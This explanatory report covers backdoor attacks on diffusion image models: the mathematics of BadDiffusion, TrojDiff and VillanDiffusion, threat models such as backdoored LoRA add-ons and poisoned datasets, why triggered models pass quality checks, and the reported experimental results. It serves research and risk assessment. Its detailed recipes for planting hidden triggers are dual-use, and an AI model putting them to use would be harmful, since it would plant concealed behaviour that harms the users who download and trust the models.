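# Backdoor attacks on diffusion models and their use in risk assessment

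## What diffusion models and backdoors are

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image programs work this way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into the model. The model generates normal images unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it produces an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target.

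Research on the subject goes back to *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022), which describes a backdoor planted in the denoising process itself. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares nine attacks and four defences. In most of this work, the researchers build the backdoor themselves in a laboratory and report how well it works. Chou and colleagues call their work red-teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of those responsible for it, or of the public, to find its weaknesses. Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is, how severe it would be and what reduces it. A successful laboratory attack is one input to such an estimate, and how much it contributes depends on the models, the attackers and the measurements.

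### How a diffusion model makes an image

The standard design is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), in the form presented in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). One half of the model destroys images and the other half makes them.

The destroying half, the forward process, runs only during training. It takes a real image x_0 and, at each of T steps, shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, with variance β_t at step t. Since sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, nobody has to run the steps one by one. A single formula jumps straight to any step:

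x_t = √(ᾱ_t) x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is noise, with one standard normal number for each pixel value. ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t, so it falls from nearly 1 towards 0. As it falls, the picture fades and noise replaces it, while the overall scale stays about the same. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, the original picture has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, so x_T is practically pure noise.

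The denoiser is the neural network that learns to undo this. In each round of training the software picks an image and a random step t, makes x_t with the formula above, and gives the denoiser x_t and t. The denoiser has to say which noise went in. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the squared error of the guess:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

This loss is a simplified version of one derived from a bound on how probable the model makes the training images. The full loss gives each step t a different weight. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights because this produced better images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the simple loss gave an FID of 3.17 and the full loss gave 13.51. FID is an image-quality score, defined below, and lower is better.

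Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler, which is the procedure that carries out the denoising steps, draws a starting noise x_T and then repeats, from t = T down to 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z

where α_t = 1 − β_t. The bracket subtracts a small portion of the noise that the denoiser thinks it sees, and the factor in front reverses the shrinking. The last term adds a dash of fresh noise z, except at the final step. Samplers that keep this term are SDE samplers (from "stochastic differential equation"). Others, the ODE samplers (from "ordinary differential equation"), leave it out, so that the starting noise alone determines the result. The best known of these, DDIM, can also skip steps, which makes it faster at some cost in quality, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024) explain in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*.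 Both kinds can use the same trained denoiser.

The usual training loss leaves room for a backdoor because it doesn't determine what the denoiser should do when the noise has a fixed pattern added to it. The denoiser trains only on real images mixed with noise centred on zero, since patterned noise never occurs in normal use. Whoever trains the model can therefore choose how it responds to the pattern, and Chou and colleagues did so by adding a second, altered forward process to the training.

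### The parts of a text-to-image model

A plain DDPM takes no instructions. If it was trained on faces, for example, it generates faces. Text-to-image models need more parts, and an attacker can target each of them. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the architecture behind Stable Diffusion.

- The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its words.
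- The denoiser predicts the noise to remove at each step, as before, but now with the prompt as an extra input. It is a U-Net (a network that first shrinks and then re-enlarges the image) in older models and a transformer in many newer ones.
- Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser link the two, so that the words can steer the picture.
- An autoencoder compresses images before the diffusion process and expands them afterwards, which saves a great deal of computation.

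Cross-attention deserves its formula, since several attacks and defences go through it:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The matrix Q comes from the half-finished image, and K and V come from the encoded prompt. Each region of the image gets a score for how well it matches each word, and takes in information from the words in proportion to those scores (d is a scaling constant). If an attacker changes what a word contributes through K and V, the same prompt produces a different image.

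Some models have more than one text encoder. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second one to the Stable Diffusion design and made the U-Net three times larger.

Retraining a whole model is expensive, so hobbyists mostly share small add-on sets of weights called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The technique comes from language models, where *LoRA* (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training only small matrices beside them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the add-on changes it to W + αBA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and the user sets the strength α. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a LoRA of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

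*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes. People share them in large numbers, and the paper cites a figure of 868,069 LoRAs trained in a month on Civitai, one of the main sharing sites. A LoRA on Civitai usually comes with one or more "trigger words", which the user types to call up the character or style that the LoRA adds. These words are public and harmless, so from here on, "trigger" means only the hidden kind used in backdoors.

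### Backdoor, trigger and target

To build a backdoored face generator, Chou and colleagues took a public diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and trained it further with altered data and an altered loss. The resulting model generates faces from ordinary noise. If a drawing of eyeglasses is added to the noise, the model generates the same picture of a cat, whatever the rest of the noise looks like. The eyeglasses are the trigger and the cat is the target. The cat is a harmless stand-in for an image that someone would object to.

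An attacker wants a backdoored model to have both high utility, which is how well it performs when no trigger is present, and high specificity, which is how reliably the trigger produces the target.

In its glossary and survey of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces backdoor attacks to 2017 work on image classifiers. In that work, a small patch in the corner of a photograph made the classifier assign a label the attacker had chosen. Attackers have a wider choice of targets with a generator because its output isn't limited to a fixed set of labels. Lin and colleagues sort these targets into five kinds: one fixed image, a patch stamped onto an otherwise normal image, an extra object, a swapped object (a cat where the prompt asked for a dog), and a change of style.

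A trigger can sit in the starting noise, in an image that the user wants repaired, or in the prompt. NIST adds that an effective trigger must be rare in normal operation, since otherwise users would come across it and grow suspicious. Some attackers, however, want ordinary users to activate the trigger. Chen and colleagues distinguish a harmful function that only the attacker's secret key can unlock from what they call concept hijacking, which ties a general keyword to a promotion or a piece of propaganda so that unsuspecting people set it off. Estimates of harm therefore depend on what the attacker does with the model in the first case and on what the model shows everyone else in the second.

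Two neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with backdoors.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model, for instance one worded so that a filter fails to recognise a request for a violent image. The attacker needs no access to the model before its release and changes nothing inside it, but exploits a weakness that the developers left by accident. A backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the model or its training data beforehand. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors to poor control over training, through either poisoned datasets or third-party models that already contain a backdoor. Jailbreaks and backdoors can produce the same image, but they need different remedies because a better prompt filter does nothing about a trigger hidden in the starting noise.

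Ordinary data poisoning also involves tampering, but it has no trigger. The attacker corrupts part of the training data, and the model becomes worse or biased in normal use. NIST calls the crudest version availability poisoning, which degrades the model's overall performance until it is useless. Chen and colleagues describe a narrower attack, by Shan and colleagues, that targets specific prompts and leaves the model unable to draw anything meaningful for them. Any user can see this kind of damage, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger stays hidden from ordinary users. But if the trigger is a word that thousands of people type every day, whether to call the attack a backdoor or ordinary poisoning is partly a matter of taste.

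### Three kinds of attacker

How hard a backdoor is to plant depends on what the attacker controls. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want. The literature on diffusion models uses many threat models, most of which fall into three groups.

In Chou and colleagues' paper, the attacker publishes a whole model, and users download it from an online repository, trusting whoever trained it. The attacker controls all of the training, including the data, the loss function and the settings, and can start from scratch or from somebody else's clean model. Chou and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people already download third-party models such as Waifu Diffusion, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. Truong and colleagues likewise note that an attacker can easily spread a manipulated model on open platforms like Hugging Face.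 The attacker still has to get people to choose their version over the original.

The attacker may be **the publisher of an add-on or an altered component**, who controls one part of the model while somebody else made the rest. In *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), the attacker can retrain one or more text encoders but has no access to the denoiser or the encoders' original training data. Later, the attacker can only type the trigger into a prompt.

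The LoRA version has drawn more attention recently. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for requiring the victim to download an entire compromised model. A LoRA avoids this because users collect LoRAs freely and attach them to models they already trust. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has consumer hardware and doesn't know which base model the user will choose, what strength the user will set, or which other LoRAs the user will mix in. The attack is harder to design because the backdoor has to survive all these choices. However, mixing can also help the attacker spread the backdoor, since users who like a mixture often upload it again under their own name, including the backdoor if it survived.

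The weakest attacker can only supply data, by putting images and captions where a developer will collect them. The developer then trains the model with an ordinary loss and unmodified code. Truong and colleagues see a risk here because developers train large diffusion models on data from many open sources, and some of that data may be poisoned. Chen and colleagues call the power to manipulate massive public datasets an impractical assumption, but NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. These views are partly compatible, because an attacker can control a fraction of the data, but how large a fraction an attack needs is an open question.

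### Why a backdoored model passes inspection

Chou and colleagues describe how a careful user checks a downloaded model before adopting it. The user generates a batch of images, computes a standard quality score against the dataset the publisher says the model was trained on, and keeps the model if the score is at least as good as the publisher promised.

This quality check catches badly trained models and would catch availability poisoning, which NIST says usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics. But it misses backdoors because every image in the batch starts from ordinary noise.

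Ordinary noise is very unlikely to contain the trigger by chance, as a rough calculation shows. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. Suppose the trigger shifts just 1,000 of them by half a standard deviation each, and the backdoor fires whenever the noise lies closer to the shifted centre than to the normal one. The total shift has a length of 0.5 × √1000, or about 15.8. Ordinary noise would have to stray half that distance, 7.9 standard deviations, in the direction of the shift. The chance of this is about 10⁻¹⁵ per image, so a user who inspects even ten million images will see only faces. There is no comparable figure for a trigger in the prompt, but an odd character that nobody types is about as unlikely to be discovered.

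The attacker can also run the same test before publishing. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, the attacker does so and releases the model only once the clean images are as good as advertised and the triggered ones are close enough to the target. In some of their experiments, the backdoored model got a better quality score than the clean model it came from, so a user choosing between the two by score would have picked the backdoored one.

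Add-ons get even less inspection. Chen and colleagues report that people choose LoRAs by preview images and download counts. The sharing platforms run automated scanners and human review on the previews, and may check for copies of popular files. According to Chen and colleagues, the platforms lack a tool that examines the weights, where the backdoor is.

### How researchers measure success

Four numbers recur in the experiments, and each has a weakness worth knowing before meeting the results.

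FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures utility. An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of features, and the score compares the features of the generated images (g) with those of real ones (r):

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The first term is the distance between the two averages. The second compares how the features spread and vary together. Lower is better, and zero would mean the two groups match on both counts. FID describes images as a group, so a single cat among ten thousand faces would barely change the score. The score also depends on the comparison set. Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the images it had trained on and 5.24 against images it had not seen. Comparing a backdoored model with its clean counterpart in the same study is safer than comparing scores across studies.

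Mean squared error (MSE) measures specificity when the target is one fixed image. It is the average squared pixel difference between the generated image and the attacker's target, so a low value means a successful attack. Chou and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 triggered starting noises. MSE doesn't work when the target is "a cat instead of a dog", because there is no single correct cat image to compare with.

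For such targets, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that yield the target. This rate can depend heavily on how the images are judged. Lin and colleagues used both a standard image classifier and the language model GPT-4o. For one attack that swaps dogs for cats, the success rate was 37 percent with the classifier and 61 percent with GPT-4o. They also introduced the preservation success rate, which measures whether the image still matches the rest of the prompt. This matters because an attack that turns "a dog on a beach" into a cat on a beach is much harder to notice than one that loses the beach.

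The poison rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Some attacks edit the weights directly, so they have no poison rate. How hard a given rate is to reach depends on the threat model. Chou and colleagues found that 5 percent was enough in most of their settings on small images. An attacker who publishes a whole model can easily reach that rate because they control all the training data, but one who can only post images on the web would need to get fifty million of them into a billion-image collection.

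## Theory: how a second generation process is trained into a model

The attacks in this section change the training procedure so that the denoiser also learns a second process, which starts from noise containing the trigger and ends at the target. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier through the data alone, by adding a trigger to some training images and mislabeling them. This doesn't work for a trigger in a diffusion model's starting noise, because the training data contain nothing to mislabel.

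### Why false labels are not enough

A classifier learns the link between a trigger and a false label as it learns any other pattern in its data, so the attacker does not need to change the training program.

A plain DDPM is trained on images alone, and the training program generates the noise ε that the model learns to predict. If an attacker who could alter only the images stamped eyeglasses on some of the faces, the model would draw more faces with eyeglasses. If the attacker added many copies of the cat, the model would sometimes draw the cat. Neither change would teach the model to draw the cat when the starting noise contains eyeglasses, because the program still trains only on noise centred on zero.

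*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) compares this with attacks on older generators such as GANs (generative adversarial networks), where an attacker can train the model directly on pairs of triggered inputs and target outputs. The diffusion loss has no such explicit pairs. The paper also points out that the process works with values scaled to roughly −1 to 1, so simply adding a trigger to the noise would cause a practical problem by changing that range.

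*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) goes further and states that traditional data poisoning "does not work with diffusion models". The reason given is that the denoiser learns the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. (The predicted noise is this direction, rescaled and with its sign reversed.) This is too strong as a general claim, because the caption in a text-to-image model plays much the same part as a label, so an attacker can pair a triggered caption with the target image. The paper's own caption attack does this with the ordinary denoising loss. The mathematics below is for triggers in the starting noise or in an input image.

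### A forward process that ends in shifted noise

Chou and colleagues named their original attack BadDiffusion. It keeps the ordinary forward process for most of the training images and gives the poisoned ones a different process:

x′_t = √(ᾱ_t) x′_0 + (1 − √(ᾱ_t)) r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here x′_0 is the target and r is a triggered image, which the attacker makes by pasting the trigger onto a training image. Only the middle term is new, and its weight rises from 0 towards 1 while the target's weight falls from 1 towards 0. The cat therefore fades into a face with the drawn eyeglasses, and noise builds up over both.

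The formula for a single step makes the idea clearer:

x′_t = √α_t x′_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) r + √β_t ε

Subtracting r from both sides gives

x′_t − r = √α_t (x′_{t−1} − r) + √β_t ε

This is the ordinary forward process, except that it measures every pixel from r, the triggered image, instead of from zero. It therefore shrinks the target towards the triggered image, whereas ordinary training shrinks images towards zero, which is mid-grey on a scale from −1 to 1.

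A one-pixel image illustrates this. The target is 1, r is −0.5, and we compare the backdoored process with the ordinary process for a pixel that also starts at 1.

| ᾱ | Mean, ordinary process | Mean, backdoored process | Standard deviation, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

At ᾱ = 0.25, for example, the backdoored mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The clean and backdoored processes are hard to tell apart early on. By the end, neither retains any of the original pixel, and their noise differs only in its mean.

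The BadDiffusion paper by Chou and colleagues contains two versions of the weight on r. It defines the process with 1 − √(ᾱ_t), but the text beside its formula for the reverse step has √(1 − ᾱ_t). At ᾱ = 0.25, the second version would make the weight 0.87 instead of 0.5 and the mean of the example pixel 0.07 instead of 0.25. The first version is correct. It agrees with the paper's single-step formula and is used in the full derivation in the appendix. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) also uses it when restating the attack.

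### How one denoiser learns two mappings

The victim runs an ordinary sampler, which contains no information about r. At each step that sampler divides the image by √α_t to undo the shrinking towards zero. A backdoored image shrank towards r instead, so this division alone gives the wrong result, and the denoiser's output has to correct the error.

The size of the correction follows from setting the step the sampler takes equal to the step that would reverse the backdoored process. The result is a loss with two cases:

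- For an ordinary image: ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²
- For a poisoned image: ‖ε + λ_t r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖², where λ_t = (1 − √α_t) √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

For poisoned examples, the model is trained to predict the noise plus λ_t times the triggered image, rather than the noise alone. An attacker who can only supply data can't make this change, because it is in the loss function.

In the one-pixel example, the correction keeps the mean of the triggered noise at −0.5 during the first step of generation. The mean should stay there because almost nothing of the target has appeared yet. Ho and colleagues' settings give α = 0.98 at this step, and ᾱ can be treated as 0. Dividing by √0.98 moves the mean to −0.505. The share λ is about 0.5, so the denoiser's output contains a correction of about 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The sampler multiplies this output by about 0.02 and subtracts it, which brings the mean back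 to −0.500.

It remains to explain why one network can hold both mappings without mixing them up. A network that minimises squared error learns to give the average right answer for each input. If an input could have come from either process, its ideal output is a weighted average:

ideal output = (1 − w) × (average ordinary answer) + w × (average backdoored answer)

The weight w is the probability that the input came from the backdoored process. Write p for the poison rate, and q and q′ for how probable the input is under the ordinary and the backdoored process. Then

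w = p q′ / (p q′ + (1 − p) q)

A backdoor would fail if its trigger shifted only a single pixel value. At a poison rate of 5 percent, a pixel value of −0.5 at the end of the forward process gives w of about 0.056. The denoiser would treat it almost entirely as ordinary noise, because ordinary noise often takes that value. If the trigger instead shifts 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 each, noise at the shifted centre is e¹²⁵ times more probable under the backdoored process than under the ordinary one, so w is practically 1 there and practically 0 for ordinary noise. The denoiser therefore learns to take ordinary noise to ordinary images and shifted noise to the target.

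In the formula, when w is close to 0, the ideal output is the same as that of a clean model, so a backdoor doesn't have to reduce utility. When the two kinds of noise hardly overlap, the poison rate p has almost no effect on the ideal output, which is why a low rate can be enough. In practice the poison rate still matters, because the network has a limited size and is trained on a limited number of examples.

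The attack as Chou and colleagues run it differs slightly from this derivation. During training, r is a whole photograph with the trigger pasted on, but when they test the backdoor, they add only the trigger to the noise. The network must generalise from the first case to the second, which the derivation does not guarantee. In the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues address this for one family of models by adding training examples in which r is the trigger alone.

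### TrojDiff's altered sampler

TrojDiff appeared at about the same time and distributes the work differently. It blends the trigger δ into the noise in a proportion set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Triggered noise has the form

(1 − γ) δ + γ ε

so it has a mean of μ = (1 − γ) δ and a standard deviation of γ. Blending keeps the values in roughly the normal range, which solves the scaling problem that Chen and colleagues raised. The forward process that leads to this noise is

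x_t = √(ᾱ_t) x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) (μ + γ ε)

With a trigger value of −0.5 and γ = 0.6, the example pixel ends with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6. This noise is both shifted and narrower than ordinary noise, whereas BadDiffusion only shifts its mean.

Each step of the process needs a coefficient k_t that sets how much of μ to add. The condition in the TrojDiff paper gives the formula k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − √α_t √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}), although Chen and colleagues write that they could not find a formula and so compute k_t numerically.

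The choice of γ is a compromise. If γ is close to 1, triggered noise looks so much like ordinary noise that the denoiser can't tell them apart. If γ is very small, there is little randomness left to turn into varied images. Chen and colleagues got their best results with γ = 0.6. For a trigger that covers only a corner of the image, they found that even the covered pixels need some noise. With none, the model tended to leave a grey patch in the corner, but 10 percent noise was enough to prevent this.

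The bigger difference from BadDiffusion is in the loss. TrojDiff trains the denoiser to predict plain ε for triggered inputs too, with no added share of the trigger. The correction has to come from somewhere, and TrojDiff puts it in the sampler. At each step, the altered sampler estimates the finished image as

[x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) (γ ε_θ(x_t, t) + μ)] / √(ᾱ_t)

and then adds the right amount of μ back for the next step. This works only if the sampler has both μ and γ. In Chen and colleagues' threat model the user runs the ordinary sampler and gets ordinary images, while the attacker has a separate sampler for triggered noise. An attacker who wants somebody else's installation to produce the target would therefore have to replace the sampling code as well as the model, and sampling code is easier to inspect than weights.

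### One formula for many samplers

VillanDiffusion generalises BadDiffusion to other diffusion models and to unmodified samplers. Its forward process is

x′_t = α̂(t) x′_0 + ρ̂(t) r + β̂(t) ε

The three functions are schedules. At step t, the content schedule α̂ sets how much of the target remains, the noise schedule β̂ sets how much noise is present, and the correction schedule ρ̂ sets how much of the triggered image has been added. Setting them to √(ᾱ_t), √(1 − ᾱ_t) and 1 − √(ᾱ_t), respectively, gives BadDiffusion. Other choices cover score-based models, an older family in which the content stays at full strength and the noise grows until it hides the image.

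Truong and Le write one step of each of the three attacks in the same form. Each step keeps a share a(t) of the previous image, adds a share b(t) of the trigger, and adds noise with variance c(t). TrojDiff's variance is given below with γ squared, as in the original paper; Truong and Le leave out the square.

| Attack | Image kept, a(t) | Trigger added, b(t) | Noise variance, c(t) | What supplies the correction |
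|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √α_t | 1 − √α_t | 1 − α_t | Denoiser, for SDE samplers only |
| TrojDiff | √α_t | k_t (1 − γ) | γ² (1 − α_t) | Altered sampler |
| VillanDiffusion | α̂(t) / α̂(t−1) | From ρ̂ and α̂ | From β̂ and α̂ | Denoiser, for the type of sampler chosen in training |

The last column contains VillanDiffusion's central result. BadDiffusion had reported that the attack was weak with two fast samplers, DDIM and DPM-Solver. Chou and colleagues attributed this to the samplers dropping DDPM's assumption that each step depends only on the one before it, and they suspected that a better correction term would help. VillanDiffusion supplies that term and explains the weakness more exactly.

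It treats generation as a continuous process and uses a number ζ to set how much fresh noise the sampler adds, with ζ = 1 for SDE samplers and ζ = 0 for ODE samplers. Both can follow the same distribution of images from noise to picture. At each step, an SDE sampler subtracts some of the predicted noise and then adds fresh noise, while an ODE sampler subtracts half as much and adds none. The sampler multiplies the denoiser's output by (1 + ζ)/2 × G², where G depends on the schedules.

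To stay on the path to the target, the image also needs a push of H r at each step, where H comes from the schedules too. This push is the same for every sampler. Since the push has to come through the denoiser's output, which the sampler multiplies, the output must contain the push divided by the multiplier. The correction is therefore

2H / ((1 + ζ) G²) × r

The required correction is (H/G²) r for an SDE sampler and twice that for an ODE sampler. It enters the training loss with a minus sign because the sampler subtracts the denoiser's output. H is negative for BadDiffusion's schedules, so the term becomes an addition of λ_t r. BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to supply the SDE correction, which is half of what an ODE sampler requires.

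The example pixel confirms the factor of two. In the first step, division by √0.98 moved the mean from −0.5 to −0.505, and the SDE sampler used the correction of −0.25 to bring it back to −0.500. DDIM without fresh noise multiplies the same correction by about 0.01 instead of 0.02, which brings the mean back only to −0.5025. The error is tiny, but it recurs in the same direction at every step, which probably moves the image out of the region where the denoiser has learned to produce the target.

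DDIM allows a direct test because it has a setting, η, for the amount of fresh noise. At η = 0 it is an ODE sampler, and at η = 1 it adds as much noise as DDPM does. According to the theory, BadDiffusion should fail at 0 and work at 1. The section of the VillanDiffusion paper that discusses this states the result the other way round, with BadDiffusion working at 0 and failing at 1. This must be a slip, because the numbers in the appendix agree with the theory. For a backdoor with a picture of a hat as its target, Chou and colleagues report these errors (MSE, where a clean model scores about 0.241):

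| | η = 0 (ODE) | η = 1 (SDE) |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.236 | 0.019 |
| VillanDiffusion, trained for ODE samplers | 0.00004 | 0.146 |

At η = 0, BadDiffusion performs barely better than a model with no backdoor. VillanDiffusion fails in the opposite case, where its correction is twice as large as it should be.

BadDiffusion's error stays near 0.24 as η rises from 0 to 0.8. If ζ equals η², as a comparison of the noise terms suggests, the correction at η = 0.8 is only about a fifth too small, yet the attack fails as completely as it does at η = 0. The formula correctly predicts which correction suits which sampler, but not how far off the correction can be before the attack fails.

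An attacker must therefore choose a type of sampler in advance. The denoiser receives the noisy image and the step number, but not the type of sampler, so it can't adjust its correction to match. The user usually picks the sampler later, so the attacker has to guess. The guess needn't be very precise, because the correction for ζ = 0 suits the whole family of ODE samplers, which includes many of the popular fast ones.

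The correction also shifts the denoiser's output, and some detectors look for this shift. Truong and Le calculate λ_t for BadDiffusion and find that it doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of trigger or target. It is about 0.5 at the first step of generation and then declines roughly in proportion to the remaining noise, to about 0.43 at ᾱ = 0.25 and 0.22 at ᾱ = 0.81. By VillanDiffusion's formula, λ_t should be about twice as large for a backdoor trained for ODE samplers.

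### From a possible attack to a likely one

These derivations show that the design of a diffusion model does not rule out a second process. An attacker who controls the loss function can choose one whose ideal solution generates normal images from normal noise and the target from triggered noise. VillanDiffusion adds the condition that the correction must suit the sampler. A defender can infer from this that a BadDiffusion model tested only with DDIM at η = 0 would look harmless even to someone who had the trigger.

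The results hold for an ideal denoiser. Experiments are needed to show whether a real network gets close enough to the ideal, and after how much training. The theory also replaces the true reverse step with an approximation, as DDPM does. Chou and colleagues note that their framework does not cover models such as Cold Diffusion, which follow a different kind of process.

A derivation cannot show that anyone would mount such an attack. The equations assume that the attacker controls the training, that a victim adopts the model, and that triggered noise reaches it. The last assumption is harder to meet than it looks, because the starting noise normally comes from a random number generator inside the user's own software. The equations are also the same whether the trigger is meant for harm or for a legitimate purpose. In the VillanDiffusion paper, Chou and colleagues list inappropriate content,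 spoofing and the mass production of biased datasets among the possible uses, but they also mention watermarking. The owner of a model could train in a secret trigger and later use it to prove that a copy came from them.

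## Experiments with triggers in the starting noise

The first experiments appeared in 2022 and 2023, in the papers that introduced BadDiffusion (Chou and colleagues), TrojDiff (Chen and colleagues) and VillanDiffusion (Chou and colleagues). In all three, the researchers controlled the training and then added the trigger to the starting noise themselves. The attacks worked well under those conditions.

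### How often the trigger works

For BadDiffusion, Chou and colleagues used two image generators released by Google. The first makes 32 by 32 pixel images like those in CIFAR-10, and the second makes 256 by 256 pixel portraits like those in CelebA-HQ. They attacked the first with two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, each 14 by 14 pixels. They paired each trigger with five targets, including a shoe and a hat.

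They conclude that a poison rate of 5 percent is enough in most of these ten settings, but their own numbers support a weaker claim. Without a backdoor, the MSE lies between 0.106 and 0.338, depending on the target. At a poison rate of 5 percent, it is still 30 to 68 percent of that value. At 10 percent it is between 1 and 6 percent of the value without a backdoor, and at 20 percent it is less than 1 percent.

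An average can't show whether every image is partly right or only some images are fully right. However, the paper also reports a structural similarity score, which is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for a perfect match. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, this score ranges from 0.27 to 0.65. Both measures are consistent with a trigger that works between about a third and two thirds of the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but one with a single chance would want a poisoning rate of 10 or 20 percent.

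The poison rate alone is also a poor guide, because the length of training matters about as much. The next table covers the grey box trigger and the hat target, for which a clean model's MSE is 0.241. The third column gives a rough count of the poisoned images seen over the whole of training, which is the poison rate multiplied by the number of passes through the data and by the 50,000 images in the training set.

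| Poison rate | Passes through the data | Poisoned examples seen | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.084 |
| 5% | 50 | 125,000 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 50 | 250,000 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.0007 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | 0.00001 |
| 5% | 400, from scratch | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 |

The attack mostly improves as the model sees more poisoned examples, whether from a higher poisoning rate or longer training. An attacker who controls the training can choose both. The relationship is only approximate, and elsewhere the paper gives 0.074 instead of 0.158 for the second row.

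Trigger size also matters, as the theory predicts. The MSE for the hat rose from 0.013 with an 18 by 18 grey box to 0.233 with a 4 by 4 box, which is hardly better than with no backdoor. The smaller box changes only 48 of the image's 3,072 numbers, so there is little signal for the denoiser to detect. Size made less difference for the stop sign.

On the portraits, Chou and colleagues found that a poisoning rate of 20 percent was enough to make the eyeglasses trigger produce the cat, with an MSE of 0.003 against 0.385 for a clean model. The grey box trigger, paired with the hat, was less reliable at that rate, with an MSE of 0.066 against 0.252 for a clean model, and worked properly only at 30 percent. They ran each portrait experiment once, whereas most of the CIFAR-10 figures are averages of three runs.

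A single fixed picture is a limited prize for an attacker. Chen and colleagues tested whether a trigger could also call up a whole class of varied images. They used CIFAR-10 and 64 by 64 pixel portraits from CelebA, and three kinds of target:

- a class the model already knew (horses for CIFAR-10, and smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths for CelebA)
- a class from outside its training data (handwritten eights)
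- one image (Mickey Mouse)

The trigger was either a picture of Hello Kitty blended into all of the noise or a white square in one corner. The table averages the results for the two triggers. Its last row compares each backdoored model with a clean model that had the same amount of extra training.

| | CIFAR-10, DDPM | CIFAR-10, DDIM | CelebA, DDPM | CelebA, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, success rate | 84.7% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 93.2% |
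| Outside class, success rate | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| One image, MSE | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.00014 | 0.00035 |
| Change in FID | +0.01 to +0.20 | +0.12 to +0.57 | −0.33 to −0.08 | −0.21 to +0.11 |

A classifier decided whether each image belonged to the target class, and it recognised only 90 percent of real horse photographs. The Hello Kitty trigger also reached 90 percent with the DDPM sampler, about the highest score the test allowed. The white square reached 79 percent. The generated handwritten eights were easy to recognise, but with DDIM on CIFAR-10, about 65 percent of them fell within the range of the genuine digits, compared with 77 percent of real digits held back for testing.

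TrojDiff's success rate also depended on the amount of training. With DDIM and the horse target, it was zero after a fifth of the planned training and 86 percent after half. All these figures come from the attacker's altered sampler, so they measure what an attacker can generate, not what a victim's software would generate.

### What the backdoor costs in image quality

BadDiffusion seemed to improve the models. The clean CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 14.83, while the models trained with a 5 percent poison rate scored between 8.09 and 9.92 (lower is better). On the portraits, the FID improved from 8.43 to 7.43 at a poison rate of 20 percent.

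The attacked models had extra training, mostly on ordinary images from the original dataset, which could explain the gain. The backdoor itself is an unlikely cause. Testing this requires comparing the attacked models with a clean model given the same extra training. Chou and colleagues trained such a model, but their report of it is inconsistent. They give its FID as about 28.59 and call this better than the original model's 14.83, although a lower FID is better.

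The control in TrojDiff is clearer. Chen and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model with an FID of 3.18. Extra training on clean data worsened the score to 4.60, and the backdoored models scored between 4.59 and 4.81, so almost all of the damage came from the extra training. A user who knew the original score might notice the decline, but couldn't tell whether a backdoor or clumsy fine-tuning had caused it.

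Fine-tuning somebody else's clean model also takes less compute than training a new one. With the grey box as the trigger, the hat as the target and a 5 percent poison rate, fine-tuning took an eighth as many passes as training from scratch and gave an FID of 8.53 instead of 18.01. Chou and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in MSE, which is fair at higher poison rates, but at 5 percent the fine-tuned model often failed to produce the hat, while the model trained from scratch produced it almost perfectly.

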